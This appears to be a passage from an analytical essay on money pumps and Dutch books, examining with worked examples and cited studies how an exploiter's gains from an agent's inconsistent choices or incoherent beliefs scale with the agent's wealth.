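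Suppose that apples cost $2 and pears $1 in January, and apples cost $1 and pears $2 in February. A household buys four apples and one pear in January, and one apple and four pears in February, so each time it buys mostly the more expensive fruit. It spends $9 each month, when the other month's basket would have cost $6. The household could have saved $3 each month by buying the other basket, so its choices form a cycle.

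A trader with a January basket in stock can sell it to the household in January for $9 and buy a February basket for $6. In February the trader sells that basket for $9 and buys back a January basket for $6. The trader then has the same stock as before and $6 more.

For a cycle of *n* purchases, let *p*ₖ be the prices at purchase *k* and *x*ₖ the basket. The money pump cost is the sum of the savings that the household passed up,

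*p*₁·(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + *p*₂·(*x*₂ − *x*₃) + … + *p*ₙ·(*x*ₙ − *x*₁),

where the dot means multiplying each price by its quantity and adding up. The money pump index divides this by what the household spent on the *n* baskets. In the example it is 6/18, or one third.

If we multiply every quantity by 1,000, the household spends $18,000, the trader extracts $6,000, and the index is still one third. The index stays the same because we assumed that a richer household buys the same baskets on a larger scale, with the same mistakes, so this isn't evidence of proportional extraction. We have to compare households to find out whether richer ones really behave like that.

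### Rich and poor households at the supermarket

Echenique and colleagues used scanner records from four grocery stores in a Midwestern American city between June 1991 and June 1993. They grouped the food purchases of 494 households into 26 four-week periods. In 395 households, at least one pair of periods formed a cycle, and searching for cycles of three and four periods added only one more. The average index was about 6%. At the average food bill of $213 a month, that is about $12.80 for each month in the cycle.

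The inconsistent households had on average about three such pairs out of a possible 325. A trader who exploited each of those pairs once would have collected roughly $77 over two years, from a food bill of about $5,500. The trader is hypothetical, because Echenique and colleagues use the money pump only to measure inconsistency and take no position on whether anyone could run one.

They then compared households by income, using the 480 for which they had the data. Their regression controls for family size and education and counts pairs without a cycle as zeros. Households earning $20,000 to $45,000 and those earning over $45,000 both had a lower index than those earning under $20,000. The gap was no larger for the top group (estimated effect −0.015) than for the middle group (−0.018), and both effects were statistically significant.

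Those coefficients apply to an underlying score, so they have to be converted into the frequency of cycles and their size as a share of spending. For a small household with little schooling, the regression implies that the chance of a cycle in any pair of periods is about 1.05% with a low income and 0.85% with a high one. The average cycle, when one occurs, is about 6.6% of spending at the low income and 6.5% at the high one. On this reading, richer households gave a trader about a fifth fewer chances to exploit them, each worth almost the same share of spending. But the model derives both frequency and size from the same score, so it can't test whether income affects them differently.

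The money pump cost in dollars is the index times the amount spent, so its income elasticity is the sum of the income elasticities of the index and of spending. Suppose a household with ten times the income spends twice as much on food and has the same index. It can then lose twice as much money, which is an elasticity of about 0.3. Echenique and colleagues chose food partly because they did not expect spending on it to change very much with income. The loss on groceries therefore probably rises with income, but much less than proportionally. The elasticity could be far higher for investments, because the amount people invest grows much faster with their wealth than their food spending does.

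There are two reasons not to put too much weight on the income result. The top group starts at $45,000 a year, far from $6 billion. The groups also contain different households, with different tastes and habits, whereas we want to know what happens to one agent as its wealth changes.

Measurement error is another problem, because the prices are shelf prices and some customers paid less with coupons. When Echenique and colleagues tested whether errors of that size could explain the cycles, they could not reject the hypothesis that every household was consistent. Their test is deliberately cautious, but even when they assumed errors a fifth as large, it rejected consistency in only about 5% of cases. If poorer households used more coupons, measurement error might explain part of the gap between income groups.

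The chance of detecting an inconsistency also varies. If a household could afford everything in one month that it could afford in another, its choices in those two months cannot form a cycle with each other. This happens more often when spending swings widely relative to prices. A household whose food bill swings a lot may therefore look consistent simply because its budgets rarely make a cycle possible, and such swings may differ between rich and poor.

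### Which cycle should the index count?

A household with several cycles has an index value for each one. Echenique and colleagues summarise these values by their mean or median. They looked only at cycles of up to four periods, because 26 periods allow about 4.4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles.

Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues (2013) objected to these averages in a comment published under the same title. Smeulders (2015) proves in *Testing Theories of Choice Behaviour* that finding the exact mean or median is as hard as counting all the cycles in a network, which nobody knows how to do quickly. The largest and smallest values are much easier to find, and a computer found them for all 494 households in a few seconds. Among the 396 households with cycles, the largest value averaged about 9.4% of spending and the smallest about 3.4%.

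A rich agent may make many more trades than a poor one, which complicates comparisons by wealth. As trades are added, the mean quickly becomes impossible to calculate. The maximum can still be calculated, but extra trades can only raise it or leave it unchanged, so an agent that trades more may look less consistent merely because we have seen more of its choices. The supermarket comparison avoids that problem because every household has 26 periods.

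Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, criticise both summaries for ignoring what a trader would actually do. In one of their examples a consumer has three cycles, worth $4, $5 and $4. The maximum picks out the $5 cycle, but a trader does better by running the two $4 cycles, which involve separate purchases, and collecting $8. In another example, removing some of the consumer's inconsistencies raises the average from $1.50 to $2, because the small cycles disappear and the larger ones remain. (The income regression doesn't have this flaw, as it uses every pair of periods and not an average for each household.)

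Their own measure is the most a trader could extract from all the purchases together. The unconstrained version lets the trader lose money in one round to make more in another, while the constrained version allows no loss in any round. A consumer whose choices fit some stable utility function always scores zero on the constrained version but may have a nonzero score on the unconstrained one.

The versions differ because of wealth effects, or anything else that makes people spend more at some times than at others. Suppose a consumer buys one unit each of two goods when both cost $1, and two units of each when both cost $2. A trader who buys the larger basket and sells the smaller one in the first period loses $2, then gains $4 by doing the reverse in the second, leaving the consumer $2 poorer. Lanier and colleagues point out that the consumer's purchases need not be irrational, since people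 might buy more of the goods in the festive season despite the higher prices. A pay rise between the periods could produce the same purchases.

Lanier and colleagues prove that the unconstrained measure is zero exactly when the purchases fit a utility function in which each dollar spent lowers utility by the same amount. With such a function, having more money never changes which goods the consumer prefers. This is close to the condition for the Ruinous Upfront Money Pump, which requires that adding the same sum to both options not change the agent's preference between them. An agent whose tastes shift as it gets richer can therefore score above zero on the unconstrained measure without having cyclic preferences. The constrained version is safer for comparing rich and poor agents.

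It also has a clear monetary meaning, as the least the consumer must have wasted while staying within budget in every period, assuming the utility function most favourable to them. It is quick to calculate because the problem reduces to a standard linear program.

### Are wealthier people more consistent?

Some of the best-known evidence on wealth and consistency comes from *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman, 2014), which scored choices in an experiment with Sydney Afriat's efficiency index. A score of 1 means that the choices fit some utility function perfectly, and a score of 0.95 means roughly that they would if we ignored any saving of up to 5% of the budget. The average score was 0.881. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this work led to the suggestion that consistency may be an important cause of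 differences in wealth.

If so, the rich would include fewer people whom an exploiter could pump, because people who waste less money end up with more of it. That would not show that becoming rich makes a person harder to pump. Wealth might also improve consistency, for instance by letting people buy education or advice, or a third factor might raise both. Chen and colleagues found that cognitive ability was one of the factors that affected consistency in their experiment, and it could easily affect earnings too. A correlation between people at one point in time can't separate these explanations. Following the same people through a large, unexpected change in wealth, such as a lottery win, would help.

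Consistency also may not be a single trait. Chen and colleagues compared two years of purchases by 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China with the same people's choices in an experiment. Each person decided 22 times how to divide 100 tokens between two accounts, only one of which would pay out, with equal chances. Average scores on Afriat's index were almost identical, at 0.941 for the experiment and 0.946 for purchases of meat and vegetables, but individuals' scores in the two settings were uncorrelated. Using the money pump index instead made no difference.

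The correlations were stronger within a single setting. In a second experiment with 302 other customers, scores on choices about risk, food and sharing money had correlations between 0.25 and 0.41. Within the supermarket, scores for different types of food or different years mostly correlated weakly and positively. Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency may be a set of skills, and that supermarket choices also contain more randomness than experimental ones.

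So a billionaire who is careless about groceries may be perfectly consistent about investments, or the reverse. Groceries are a tiny part of a large fortune, so the margins that matter for a very rich agent are mostly those in its financial decisions. Neither the supermarket records nor the small-stakes experiments measure those margins.

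## Is a Dutch-book loss set by the incoherence or by the size of the bets?

The sure loss in a Dutch book is the gap in the agent's prices multiplied by the stake. The agent's degrees of belief don't cap this loss, whereas its preferences do cap the charge in a money pump.

Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain. An exploiter sells it a bet on each outcome, and each bet pays *S* if it wins. The agent pays 0.6*S* for each bet and collects *S* from one of them, so it loses 0.2*S* whether or not it rains.

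Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) show in *Measures of incoherence* that, at the same prices, the agent loses for certain even with unequal stakes, as long as the larger is less than one and a half times the smaller. With $100 on rain and $140 on no rain, for example, the agent pays $144 and gets back at most $140. If the agent will stake up to a million dollars on rain but only $100 on no rain, the most an exploiter can be sure of taking is $20. A large sure loss therefore requires an agent that accepts large bets on both sides.

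The agent's wealth limits the stakes if it has to pay for its bets in advance. The two bets cost 1.2*S*, so an agent with wealth *W* can afford a stake of at most *W*/1.2, and its largest sure loss in one round is

0.2 × *W*/1.2 = *W*/6.

That maximum loss is $1,000 for an agent with $6,000 and $1 billion for an agent with $6 billion. If the exploiter takes the maximum every time, the agent has about 16% of its wealth left after ten rounds. An agent with prices of 0.51 and 0.51 loses at most 2% a round and still has about 82% after ten. When an agent bets everything it has, its beliefs determine what share it loses, and its wealth determines the dollar amount.

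The limit of one sixth also depends on the agent paying for each bet separately. Suppose a broker treats the two bets as one position and asks the agent to cover only the overall loss of 0.2*S*. The agent can then afford a stake of five times its wealth, and it loses everything in one round. (A broker who combines the bets has of course spotted what the agent missed.)

### Rates of incoherence

A sure loss depends on both the agent's incoherence and the stakes, so Schervish and colleagues measure incoherence by dividing the loss by a measure of the size of the bets. The rate of incoherence is the largest value this ratio can take over all choices of stakes.

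In their papers, the "bookie" is the incoherent party and the "gambler" is the exploiter. This matches the racetrack, where the bookie posts the odds, but it can confuse readers who come from philosophy. As Hájek points out, philosophers who discuss Dutch books usually call the clever party the bookie.

The size of a bet can be measured in three ways. The agent's escrow is the money the agent must set aside to cover the most it could lose on the bet, and the exploiter's escrow is the same for the exploiter. The third measure, called neutral, is the stake itself. The sizes of several bets can be combined by adding them up or by counting only the largest. For the two rain bets at a stake of $100, where the sure loss is $20, the three measures and two ways of combining them give six rates.

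| Measure of size | Size of each bet | Rate if we add the sizes | Rate if we count only the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's escrow | $60 | 20/120 = 1/6 | 20/60 = 1/3 |
| Exploiter's escrow | $40 | 20/80 = 1/4 | 20/40 = 1/2 |
| Neutral (the stake) | $100 | 20/200 = 1/10 | 20/100 = 1/5 |

The first rate in the table, 1/6, is the share of its wealth that the agent loses if it spends everything on these bets. The exploiter's rate, 1/4, is a return on investment, because the exploiter sets aside $80 and makes $20 for certain. *Two Measures of Incoherence*, an earlier paper by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), introduced both escrow rates by treating each bet as an investment by both parties. The neutral rate can't be interpreted as a share of money set aside, though Schervish and colleagues think it may have the best mathematical properties.

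In one of their examples, an agent pays $1.01 for a guaranteed dollar. It loses one cent, which is the most it can lose, so the rate based on its own escrow is 1. If it pays $5, it loses $4, which is again the most it can lose, so the rate is still 1. The neutral rate is 0.01 in the first case and 4 in the second, which fits the intuition that the second mistake is much worse.

The best book for the exploiter depends on what limits the bets. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999), in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models*, consider an agent with prices of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 for three events, exactly one of which must happen. At a stake of $100 on each, the agent pays $150 to receive $100 and loses $50. If the exploiter leaves out the third event, the agent pays $130 and receives at most $100, so the sure loss falls to $30. But the exploiter's escrow also falls, from $150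 to $70, so its sure profit per dollar of escrow rises from 1/3 to 3/7.

An exploiter who is short of money should therefore sell two bets. An exploiter with plenty of money should sell all three, whether the limit is the stake the agent accepts on each bet or the agent's total wealth. If the agent spends its whole fortune, it loses a third of it with three bets and at least 23% with two.

### Summing the bets or counting the largest

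The philosopher Julia Staffel objects that if we add up the stakes, a second inconsistency may leave the rate unchanged. Suppose the agent makes the same mistake about an unrelated football match, assigning probability 0.6 to a home win and 0.6 to no home win. The sure loss doubles from $20 to $40, but the total stake also doubles, from $200 to $400, so the rate stays at 1/10. If the second mistake were smaller than the first, the exploiter would get the highest rate by ignoring the football match. If we count only the largest bet, a second mistake of equal size raises the rate from 1/5 to 2/5, which reflects the worsening of the agent's beliefs.

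Dividing by the largest stake is equivalent to capping every stake at $1. *Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel, 2021) uses this version. With the cap, the largest sure loss equals the smallest total change to the agent's probabilities that would make them coherent. In the rain example, the agent could lower one of its probabilities from 0.6 to 0.4, or lower both to 0.5. The total change is 0.2 either way, and the sure loss is 20 cents.

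The choice between these measures also affects how rich and poor agents compare. If total wealth limits the betting, an equally bad second inconsistency gives the exploiter nothing extra in a single round, because the first pair of bets can use up all the agent's money. If something else caps each stake at $100, the agent loses $20 on every such pair of beliefs, however rich it is (as long as it can pay), so its total loss depends on how many pairs the exploiter finds. Rich agents probably bet on more things than poor ones, so their total loss could still grow with wealth.

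None of these rates shows how well an agent's beliefs serve it overall. *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* (2022) argues that an agent's exposure to Dutch books is a poor measure of how well its beliefs guide its actions. It instead recommends strictly proper scoring rules, which grade beliefs by accuracy so that a coherent agent always expects its own beliefs to score best. An agent with coherent but badly wrong beliefs can lose far more from them than an exploiter would take from a slightly incoherent agent. In Hájek's example, it is better to lose a penny for certain than to take a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars.

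### Does a rich agent accept larger stakes?

Ramsey, who measured stakes in utility, thought that anyone with a definite degree of belief would bet at the same odds for any stake (Wakker, *History of the Term Dutch Book*). If stakes are in money, the same claim requires utility to be linear in money. In *Dutch books*, Diecidue and Wakker (2002) call linear utility the main restriction of de Finetti's argument, but consider it reasonable for small stakes. Under Schervish and colleagues' definition of a fair price, the agent likewise has to accept the price only if the bet is small enough.

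To see how small, take a coin bet that wins or loses *s* dollars, and an agent with the power utility described earlier, where γ is relative risk aversion. On average the bet gains nothing, but the curvature of utility makes losing *s* hurt more than winning *s* helps. If *u* is the agent's utility function, the bet lowers its expected utility by about ½|*u*″(*W*)|*s*², while a small payment *π* lowers its utility by about *u*′(*W*)*π*. For power utility, |*u*″|/*u*′ is γ/*W*. Setting the two losses equal shows that the agent would pay about

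*π* = γ*s*²/(2*W*)

to get rid of the bet. (For γ = 2 the formula is exact.)

As a share of *s*, this is γ*s*/(2*W*). If we count utility as nearly linear when that share is below 1%, then with γ = 2 the bet can be up to 1% of wealth, which is $60 for an agent with $6,000 and $60 million for an agent with $6 billion. When relative risk aversion is constant, the range of bets over which de Finetti's assumption works grows in proportion to wealth.

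The range wouldn't grow with wealth at all under constant absolute risk aversion, where an agent would pay the same number of dollars to avoid a given bet at every level of wealth. But *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2009) reports that evidence from people's choices between lotteries suggests absolute risk aversion falls as wealth rises. The range therefore probably grows with wealth, though perhaps not in exact proportion.

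The agent must also want to bet. At exactly 60 cents per dollar of stake, a risk-averse agent with probability 0.6 expects no gain and would rather stay out. The exploiter has to offer a discount. Suppose the price is 55 cents and the agent has logarithmic utility (γ = 1). If it considers one bet alone, it maximises its expected utility by spending

(0.6 − 0.55)/(1 − 0.55) = 1/9

of its wealth on it. It does this for rain and again for no rain. With $6,000, it spends $667 on each bet, receives about $1,212 from the winner and loses about $121. With $6 billion, it loses about $121 million. In both cases the loss is 2% of wealth, and a price of about 55 cents is the best the exploiter can do. At a lower price the agent would bet more but lose less per dollar of stake, and at a higher price it would bet too little.

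This agent freely chooses stakes in proportion to its wealth, so the exploiter extracts a fixed share of that wealth. The share is much smaller than the one sixth the agent could lose by betting everything. If the agent instead had constant absolute risk aversion, it would choose the same dollar stake at any wealth that could cover it, and the exploiter would extract a fixed sum with the same pair of offers.

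### Two coin bets that cancel

An agent can suffer a sure loss even if its beliefs are coherent. Suppose it holds two bets on a single toss of a fair coin. One wins $100 on heads and loses $100 on tails, and the other does the reverse. The bets cancel out however the coin lands. But an agent that brackets narrowly looks at each bet alone, sees a risk, and pays to get rid of it. A company might do the same if one division gains when the euro rises, another loses the same amount, and each buys its own protection against currency swings.

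The agent pays γ*s*²/(2*W*) to get rid of each bet, so it loses γ*s*²/*W* on the pair. With γ = 2, *s* = $100 and wealth of $10,000, it pays $1 for each bet and loses $2. With wealth of $1 million, it pays one cent for each and loses two cents. The poor agent loses a hundred times as many dollars as the rich one because the rich one is much less averse to a $100 risk.

This protection disappears if the bets grow in proportion to wealth. At 1% of wealth, the agent with $10,000 again holds $100 bets and loses $2, while the agent with $1 million holds $10,000 bets and loses $200. Both lose 0.02% of their wealth. If bets instead grow with the square root of wealth, the richer agent holds $1,000 bets and loses $20, or 0.002% of its wealth.

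| Size of each bet | Loss with $10,000 | Loss with $1 million | Wealth elasticity of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 at both levels | $2 | $0.02 | −1 |
| $100, then $1,000 (square root of wealth) | $2 | $2 | 0 |
| $100, then $10,000 (1% of wealth) | $2 | $200 | 1 |

If the size of the bets varies as *W*ᵉ, the loss varies as *W*²ᵉ⁻¹. Doubling the bets quadruples the loss, because the cost of a risk grows with the square of its size, whereas in the rain example the loss only doubles. The same tastes and habit of looking at bets separately can therefore produce a loss that falls with wealth, stays fixed or rises in proportion to it. To predict which, we need to know how large rich agents' bets are.

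### Losing on unrelated bets

The coin example requires two bets that exactly offset each other. Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that an agent that brackets narrowly can also lose on unrelated bets, unless its utility function has constant absolute risk aversion. With any other utility function, the amount the agent would pay to avoid a given risk changes when a fixed sum is added to every outcome, and an exploiter can use the difference.

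Suppose the agent has $10,000 and γ = 2, and faces two choices that depend on separate coin tosses. In the first, it can pay 99 cents to avoid a toss that would win or lose it $100. It would pay up to $1, so it accepts. In the second, it can have either a toss that gives it $900 or $1,100, or $999.08 for certain. The certain sum is 92 cents less than the toss's average of $1,000. But at a wealth of about $11,000 the agent would pay only 91 cents to avoid a $100 risk, so it takes the gamble. It has paid 99 cents to remove one $100 risk when it could have removed an identical one for 92 cents. Reversing both choices would leave it with the same risk and seven cents more.

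An exploiter could gain at most about nine cents from these two choices if the agent has $10,000. If the agent has $1 million and the bets stay the same, the maximum is about a thousandth of a cent. If all the sums grow in proportion to wealth, it is about $9, a hundred times as much as with $10,000. The loss is therefore again proportional to wealth when the bets are, but with fixed bets it falls even faster as wealth grows than in the coin example.

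Rabin and Weizsäcker tested whether people really make such mistakes, using a pair of choices adapted from Tversky and Kahneman. Participants chose between:

- a sure gain of £2.40 (A), or a 25% chance of gaining £10 (B);
- a sure loss of £7.50 (C), or a 75% chance of losing £10 (D).

Someone who is cautious about gains and takes risks to avoid losses will choose A and D. Together these give a 25% chance of gaining £2.40 and a 75% chance of losing £7.60. B and C give a 25% chance of gaining £2.50 and a 75% chance of losing £7.50, which is better by 10p whatever happens.

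The laboratory experiment had 190 participants, mostly students, at University College London. Among the 53 who faced both choices for real money, 28% chose A and D. Another 45 saw the same options already added together as four combinations, and none of them chose A and D. This is strong evidence that the mistake comes from looking at the choices separately.

Larger hypothetical sums didn't make people more careful. In two further groups that made hypothetical choices, 34% chose A and D at the original amounts, and 54% did when Rabin and Weizsäcker multiplied every amount by 100. The sure loss rose from 10p to £10 but stayed at 1% of the largest prize. People might concentrate harder, though, with £1,000 of their own money at risk.

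A representative survey in the United States gave similar results with hypothetical dollars. When the two choices appeared separately, 66% of respondents picked the dominated combination, compared with 6% when the survey showed the combined outcomes. In another example, which involved a 50% chance of losing $500 and a 50% chance of winning $600, 29% picked the dominated combination even when the survey showed the combined outcomes. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation for this.

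Their statistical model attributes about 89% of the survey choices to narrow bracketing. The model makes the strong assumption that everyone has the same underlying tastes, but a rough check that allows tastes to differ also suggests that few people consider their choices together. When they divided the respondents by household income, education, mathematical skill and other characteristics, the estimated share who bracketed broadly was at most 22% in every group, and the only notable difference was between men and women. This is some evidence that higher earners bracket as narrowly as everyone else, but weak evidence about billionaires, who hardly ever appear in a survey of about a thousand people.

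The estimated tastes resembled those in prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge outcomes as gains and losses relative to their current position. If a rich person judges a £10 bet this way, their wealth doesn't affect the decision and they lose the same 10p as a student. The power-utility agent, by contrast, becomes almost indifferent to a £10 risk as it gets richer, so its wealth protects it from losses on small bets.

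Rabin and Weizsäcker also calculate that an exploiter could make someone with the estimated tastes give up about $183 in one pair of choices with outcomes between a loss of $1,550 and a gain of $2,500. For most standard utility functions, including those with constant relative risk aversion, this amount grows without limit as the range of outcomes widens. But Rabin and Weizsäcker add that narrow bracketing becomes less plausible for larger payoffs. It is hard to say whether "larger" should mean larger in dollars or relative to wealth. A person with $10,000 would consider a $1 million bet alongside everything they own, while someone with $6 billion might leave it to an employee who sees only that bet.

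### When is it reasonable to accept a book?

Diecidue and Wakker define a Dutch book as a set of preferences between gambles such that the preferred gambles, added together, pay less than the rejected ones whatever happens. This definition doesn't mention an exploiter. They prove that if an agent can rank all gambles consistently and has a fair price for each, it is free of books exactly when it maximises expected money, so any aversion to risk creates a book.

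In their example, one bet pays $20 if a coin lands heads and another pays $20 if the same coin lands tails. Someone who prefers a certain $9 to either bet would trade both bets, which together guarantee $20, for $18. Yet preferring $9 to a coin toss for $20 seems natural, and plenty of people would do it.

Curved utility can hardly explain this preference. Someone with $10,000 would need a γ of about 200 to give up $1 to avoid such a small risk, whereas the estimates that Elminejad and colleagues collected are mostly in single digits. Diecidue and Wakker think it more plausible that people give extra weight to the worse outcome. If the $20 gets a weight of 0.45 instead of 0.5, the bet is worth $9 even with linear utility.

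If curved utility caused the $2 gap, the gap would shrink towards nothing as the person's wealth grew. If the weights cause it and stay the same, the gap is still $2 when the person is a billionaire, and it becomes $2 million for prizes of $20 million. Diecidue and Wakker cite an experiment by Selten, Sadrieh and Abbing with outcomes between −$1 and $3, in which the weighting of probabilities had a larger effect than the curvature of utility. That supports their explanation, weighting, for tiny sums, but curvature presumably matters more for sums that are a large share of someone's wealth.

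They argue that books may be reasonable when one gamble hedges another. Each coin bet alone leaves the owner with a chance of getting nothing, but the two together guarantee $20, so the pair can reasonably be worth more than twice the value of one. Something similar happens with an urn that contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. Whichever colour they are betting on, many people would rather bet on an urn they know to be half red and half black, and would even accept a slightly smaller prize to do so. But a pair of bets on red and black from the unknown urn is certain to pay exactly one prize, so the uncertainty that bothered them disappears.

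Two gambles cannot hedge each other if no change of outcome raises one payoff and lowers the other, as when both pay more on heads than on tails. Diecidue and Wakker call a set of such gambles comonotonic, and they regard a book made from them as a genuine problem. Suppose someone will sell a bet that pays $10 on heads for $4, and will buy a bet that pays $20 on heads for $9. If they sell two of the first and buy one of the second, they end up with no bet and $1 less, a loss that neither hedging nor fear of getting nothing explains.

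Diecidue and Wakker don't think all other books are sensible either. A roulette player may prefer a $1 bet on any of the 37 numbers to no bet, because each could win $35. But a player who makes all 37 bets pays $37 and gets back $36. They give this as an example of irrationality. In a footnote, they say they consider their weaker principle mainly a description of how people choose, and only secondarily a standard for how people should choose.

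The economist Menahem Yaari, who derived models of this kind with linear utility, offered hedging as a rationale for them. He had discussed the wider subject in a memorial lecture, *On the Role of "Dutch Books" in the Theory of Choice* (1985). Nau and McCardle (1991) cite Yaari's work among the arguments over whether the absence of sure losses can serve as a foundation for expected utility. They argue that the absence of sure losses is a more secure foundation for theories of decisions, games and markets than the usual axioms about how agents rank their options.

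Hedging can justify a person's separate prices, but it doesn't justify losing money on the whole set of trades. Someone who sees both $20 bets together knows that the pair guarantees $20 and won't sell it for $18. They lose the $2 only if they sell one bet without thinking about the other.

Hájek's bus passenger has another good reason to value two bets at more than the sum of their separate values if neither prize alone would cover the fare but both together would. That reason wouldn't apply to a billionaire, who could pay the fare without either prize.

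## What must an exploiter have to take a share of a very large fortune?

An agent with $6 billion that assigns probability 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain can lose $1 billion in one round, but only to someone who can sell it a bet on each outcome that pays $5 billion if it wins. If both parties must set money aside for each bet separately, the exploiter has to put up $4 billion. Under the same rule, an exploiter with $1,000 can sell the agent two bets that each pay $1,250 if they win, and make $250.

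Suppose the exploiter has capital *K* and gains *g* on each dollar of it per round, while the agent's preferences or beliefs allow it to lose at most a share *s* of its wealth *W*. One round then costs the agent the smaller of

*gK* and *sW*.

In the rain example *g* is one quarter and *s* is one sixth. An exploiter with $1 million can therefore take a sixth of any fortune up to $1.5 million, but only $250,000 from any larger one. Extraction is proportional while the agent is small compared with the exploiter and becomes fixed-sum once the agent is much bigger. (The calculations in this section are again original unless they name a source.)

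### Goods and collateral

The dean could pump the professor because he controlled all three appointments. To do the same to the investor who keeps $6 billion in fund A, an exploiter needs $6 billion of fund B, unless the funds trade on an open market. In that case it can manage with $1 million of B by swapping it for $1 million of the investor's A, exchanging that A for more B on the market, and repeating the swap. Moving the whole portfolio from A to B then takes 6,000 trades with the investor. This method wouldn't work for professorships, because it requires goods that the exploiter can divide and that other people will exchange at a fair price.

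In the Upfront Money Pump, the exploiter never hands over B or C, because the agent accepts the first offer. But the agent has to believe that the exploiter would otherwise hand them over. It wouldn't pay $60 million to avoid a series of swaps with a stranger who plainly doesn't own the goods.

*Extrapolators Beware the Money Pump*, by the investment managers Haghani and White (2025), uses an invented example to show how much capital a proportional pump might need. Mr X has $200, half of it in the only share of an asset that pays no income. The share's price has risen 25% in a year to $100, and he expects the same return next year. Two traders, Ping and Pong, have $25 each. They trade a hundredth of a share with each other at $95, which leads Mr X to lower his forecast to 18.75% and sell them 0.23 of his share at that price. They then trade with each other at $100, his forecast returns to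 25%, and he buys back the 0.23 at $100. He has lost $1.15, or 0.58% of his wealth. Because his trades scale with his wealth, he loses about the same fraction of it each round, and after 1,000 rounds he has lost 99.7% of it.

The percentage of his wealth that Mr X can lose doesn't depend on how rich he is, but the capital needed to take it grows in proportion to his wealth. Ping and Pong spend about $22 on his shares in the first round, which is 11% of his wealth. If he had $200 million and a million shares, they would need about $22 million to take the same 0.58%. With their original $50, they would make less than $3 a round.

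Haghani and White add that attentive regulators would never allow the game. They mention the US prosecution of Gotbit, a firm that created artificial trading volume for cryptocurrency companies between 2018 and 2024. An exploiter also faces legal risk, which may well rise with the victim's wealth, since rich victims can afford lawyers.

### Number and speed

Ten exploiters with $1 million each can take ten times as much per round as one, until together they reach the agent's own limit, *sW*. If the number of exploiters rises in proportion to the agent's wealth, extraction is proportional again even though each of them is small. (Competition among them could change what each can charge.)

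An exploiter with little capital can also take a large fortune by trading quickly. Suppose an exploiter with $1 million gains 0.1%, or $1,000, on each trade. If it trades once a day, it makes $365,000 a year, which an agent with $6 billion would hardly notice. If it trades once a second, it could take the whole $6 billion in about 69 days without reinvesting its gains. The agent must also be willing to trade every second, so this mostly applies to agents that leave their trading to software.

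### An exploiter that reinvests

An exploiter that starts small can use its winnings to make larger trades. If it starts with $1,000 and gains 10% a round, it has 1,000 × 1.1ⁿ dollars after *n* rounds. Everything above the first $1,000 came from the agent, so the agent has lost half its wealth *W* when

1,000 × (1.1ⁿ − 1) = *W*/2.

Solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(1 + *W*/2,000) / ln 1.1.

The number of rounds is 138 for $1 billion and 211 for $1 trillion. Multiplying the wealth by a thousand adds only 73 rounds, because the number grows with the logarithm of wealth.

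| Starting wealth | Rounds to lose half: fixed $60 | Rounds to lose half: 1% share | Rounds to lose half: exploiter reinvests from $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | 50 | 69 | 15 |
| $6 million | 50,000 | 69 | 85 |
| $6 billion | 50 million | 69 | 157 |

A 10% return is plausible for a Dutch book. An agent who prices a bet on rain and a bet on no rain at about 0.545 each offers this return to anyone who must set money aside for each bet separately.

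For most of this time, the agent loses little. After 100 rounds, an agent that started with $1 billion has lost about $14 million, or 1.4%. Half of its total loss comes in the last seven or eight rounds. In the 138th round, the exploiter puts up $469 million, while the agent has only $531 million left. The calculation therefore assumes that the agent learns nothing between accepting a $1,000 trade at the start and accepting a trade worth most of its remaining fortune at the end.

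An agent that limits the size of its trades does much better. Suppose it refuses any trade in which the exploiter puts up more than $10,000. The exploiter reaches that limit after about 25 rounds and then makes $1,000 a round, so taking half of $1 billion needs about 500,000 rounds. If the limit is instead 1% of the agent's wealth, an exploiter facing a $1 billion fortune reaches it after 97 rounds and then takes 0.1% of the fortune each round. The agent loses half of its $1 billion after about 780 rounds, and an agent with $1 trillion loses half after about 850. Reinvestment therefore lets a small exploiter grow large enough to matter, but whether it then takes a fixed sum or a share each round depends on the agent's own limits.

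The exploiter's wealth must also grow faster than the agent's. At one round a day, 138 rounds take less than five months, and the agent's investment returns make little difference. At one round a year, with the agent earning 5% on its money, it would take about 270 years to leave the agent with half of what it would otherwise have had.

### Why real capital grows less smoothly

In financial economics, arbitrage is a trade that makes a certain profit from inconsistent prices. Shleifer and Vishny (1997) argue in *The Limits of Arbitrage* that almost all real arbitrage needs capital and that most of it is risky, whereas textbook arbitrage needs no capital and carries no risk.

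Shleifer and Vishny's "The Limits of Arbitrage" gives the example of two identical contracts to deliver German government bonds, one selling for DM240,000 in London and the other for DM245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt will make DM5,000 once the prices meet. Until then, the two exchanges require DM6,500 as security. If the Frankfurt price first rises to DM250,000 while the London price stays the same, the Frankfurt exchange demands another DM5,000. A trader with cash in reserve can pay this and still make the profit, but one who has reinvested everything has to close the position at a loss of DM5,000, or 77% of the original security.

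The reinvesting exploiter that earns a steady 10% stakes all its money every round, so one bad round can ruin it. Two rain bets that settle together don't carry this risk, but a money pump does, because the exploiter owns fund A or contract C between swaps and its price may fall. If the exploiter has a 1% chance of losing everything in each round, it has a 25% chance of lasting the 138 rounds it needs to take half of $1 billion, and a 12% chance of lasting the 211 rounds it needs to take half of $1 trillion. A thousandfold increase in the agent's wealth therefore only about halves the exploiter's chance of lasting long enough to take half of it.

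According to Shleifer and Vishny, a fairly small number of specialists do most arbitrage, using other people's money. Their investors can't follow the strategy, so they judge it by past returns and withdraw money after losses. In one numerical example, an asset worth 1 sells for 0.90, and the specialists have put all their funds into it. If the price drops to 0.76 before it recovers, they lose 15%, and withdrawals increase the total drop in their funds to 18%. They then have to sell some of their holdings, even though buying the asset would now return 31% instead of 11%.

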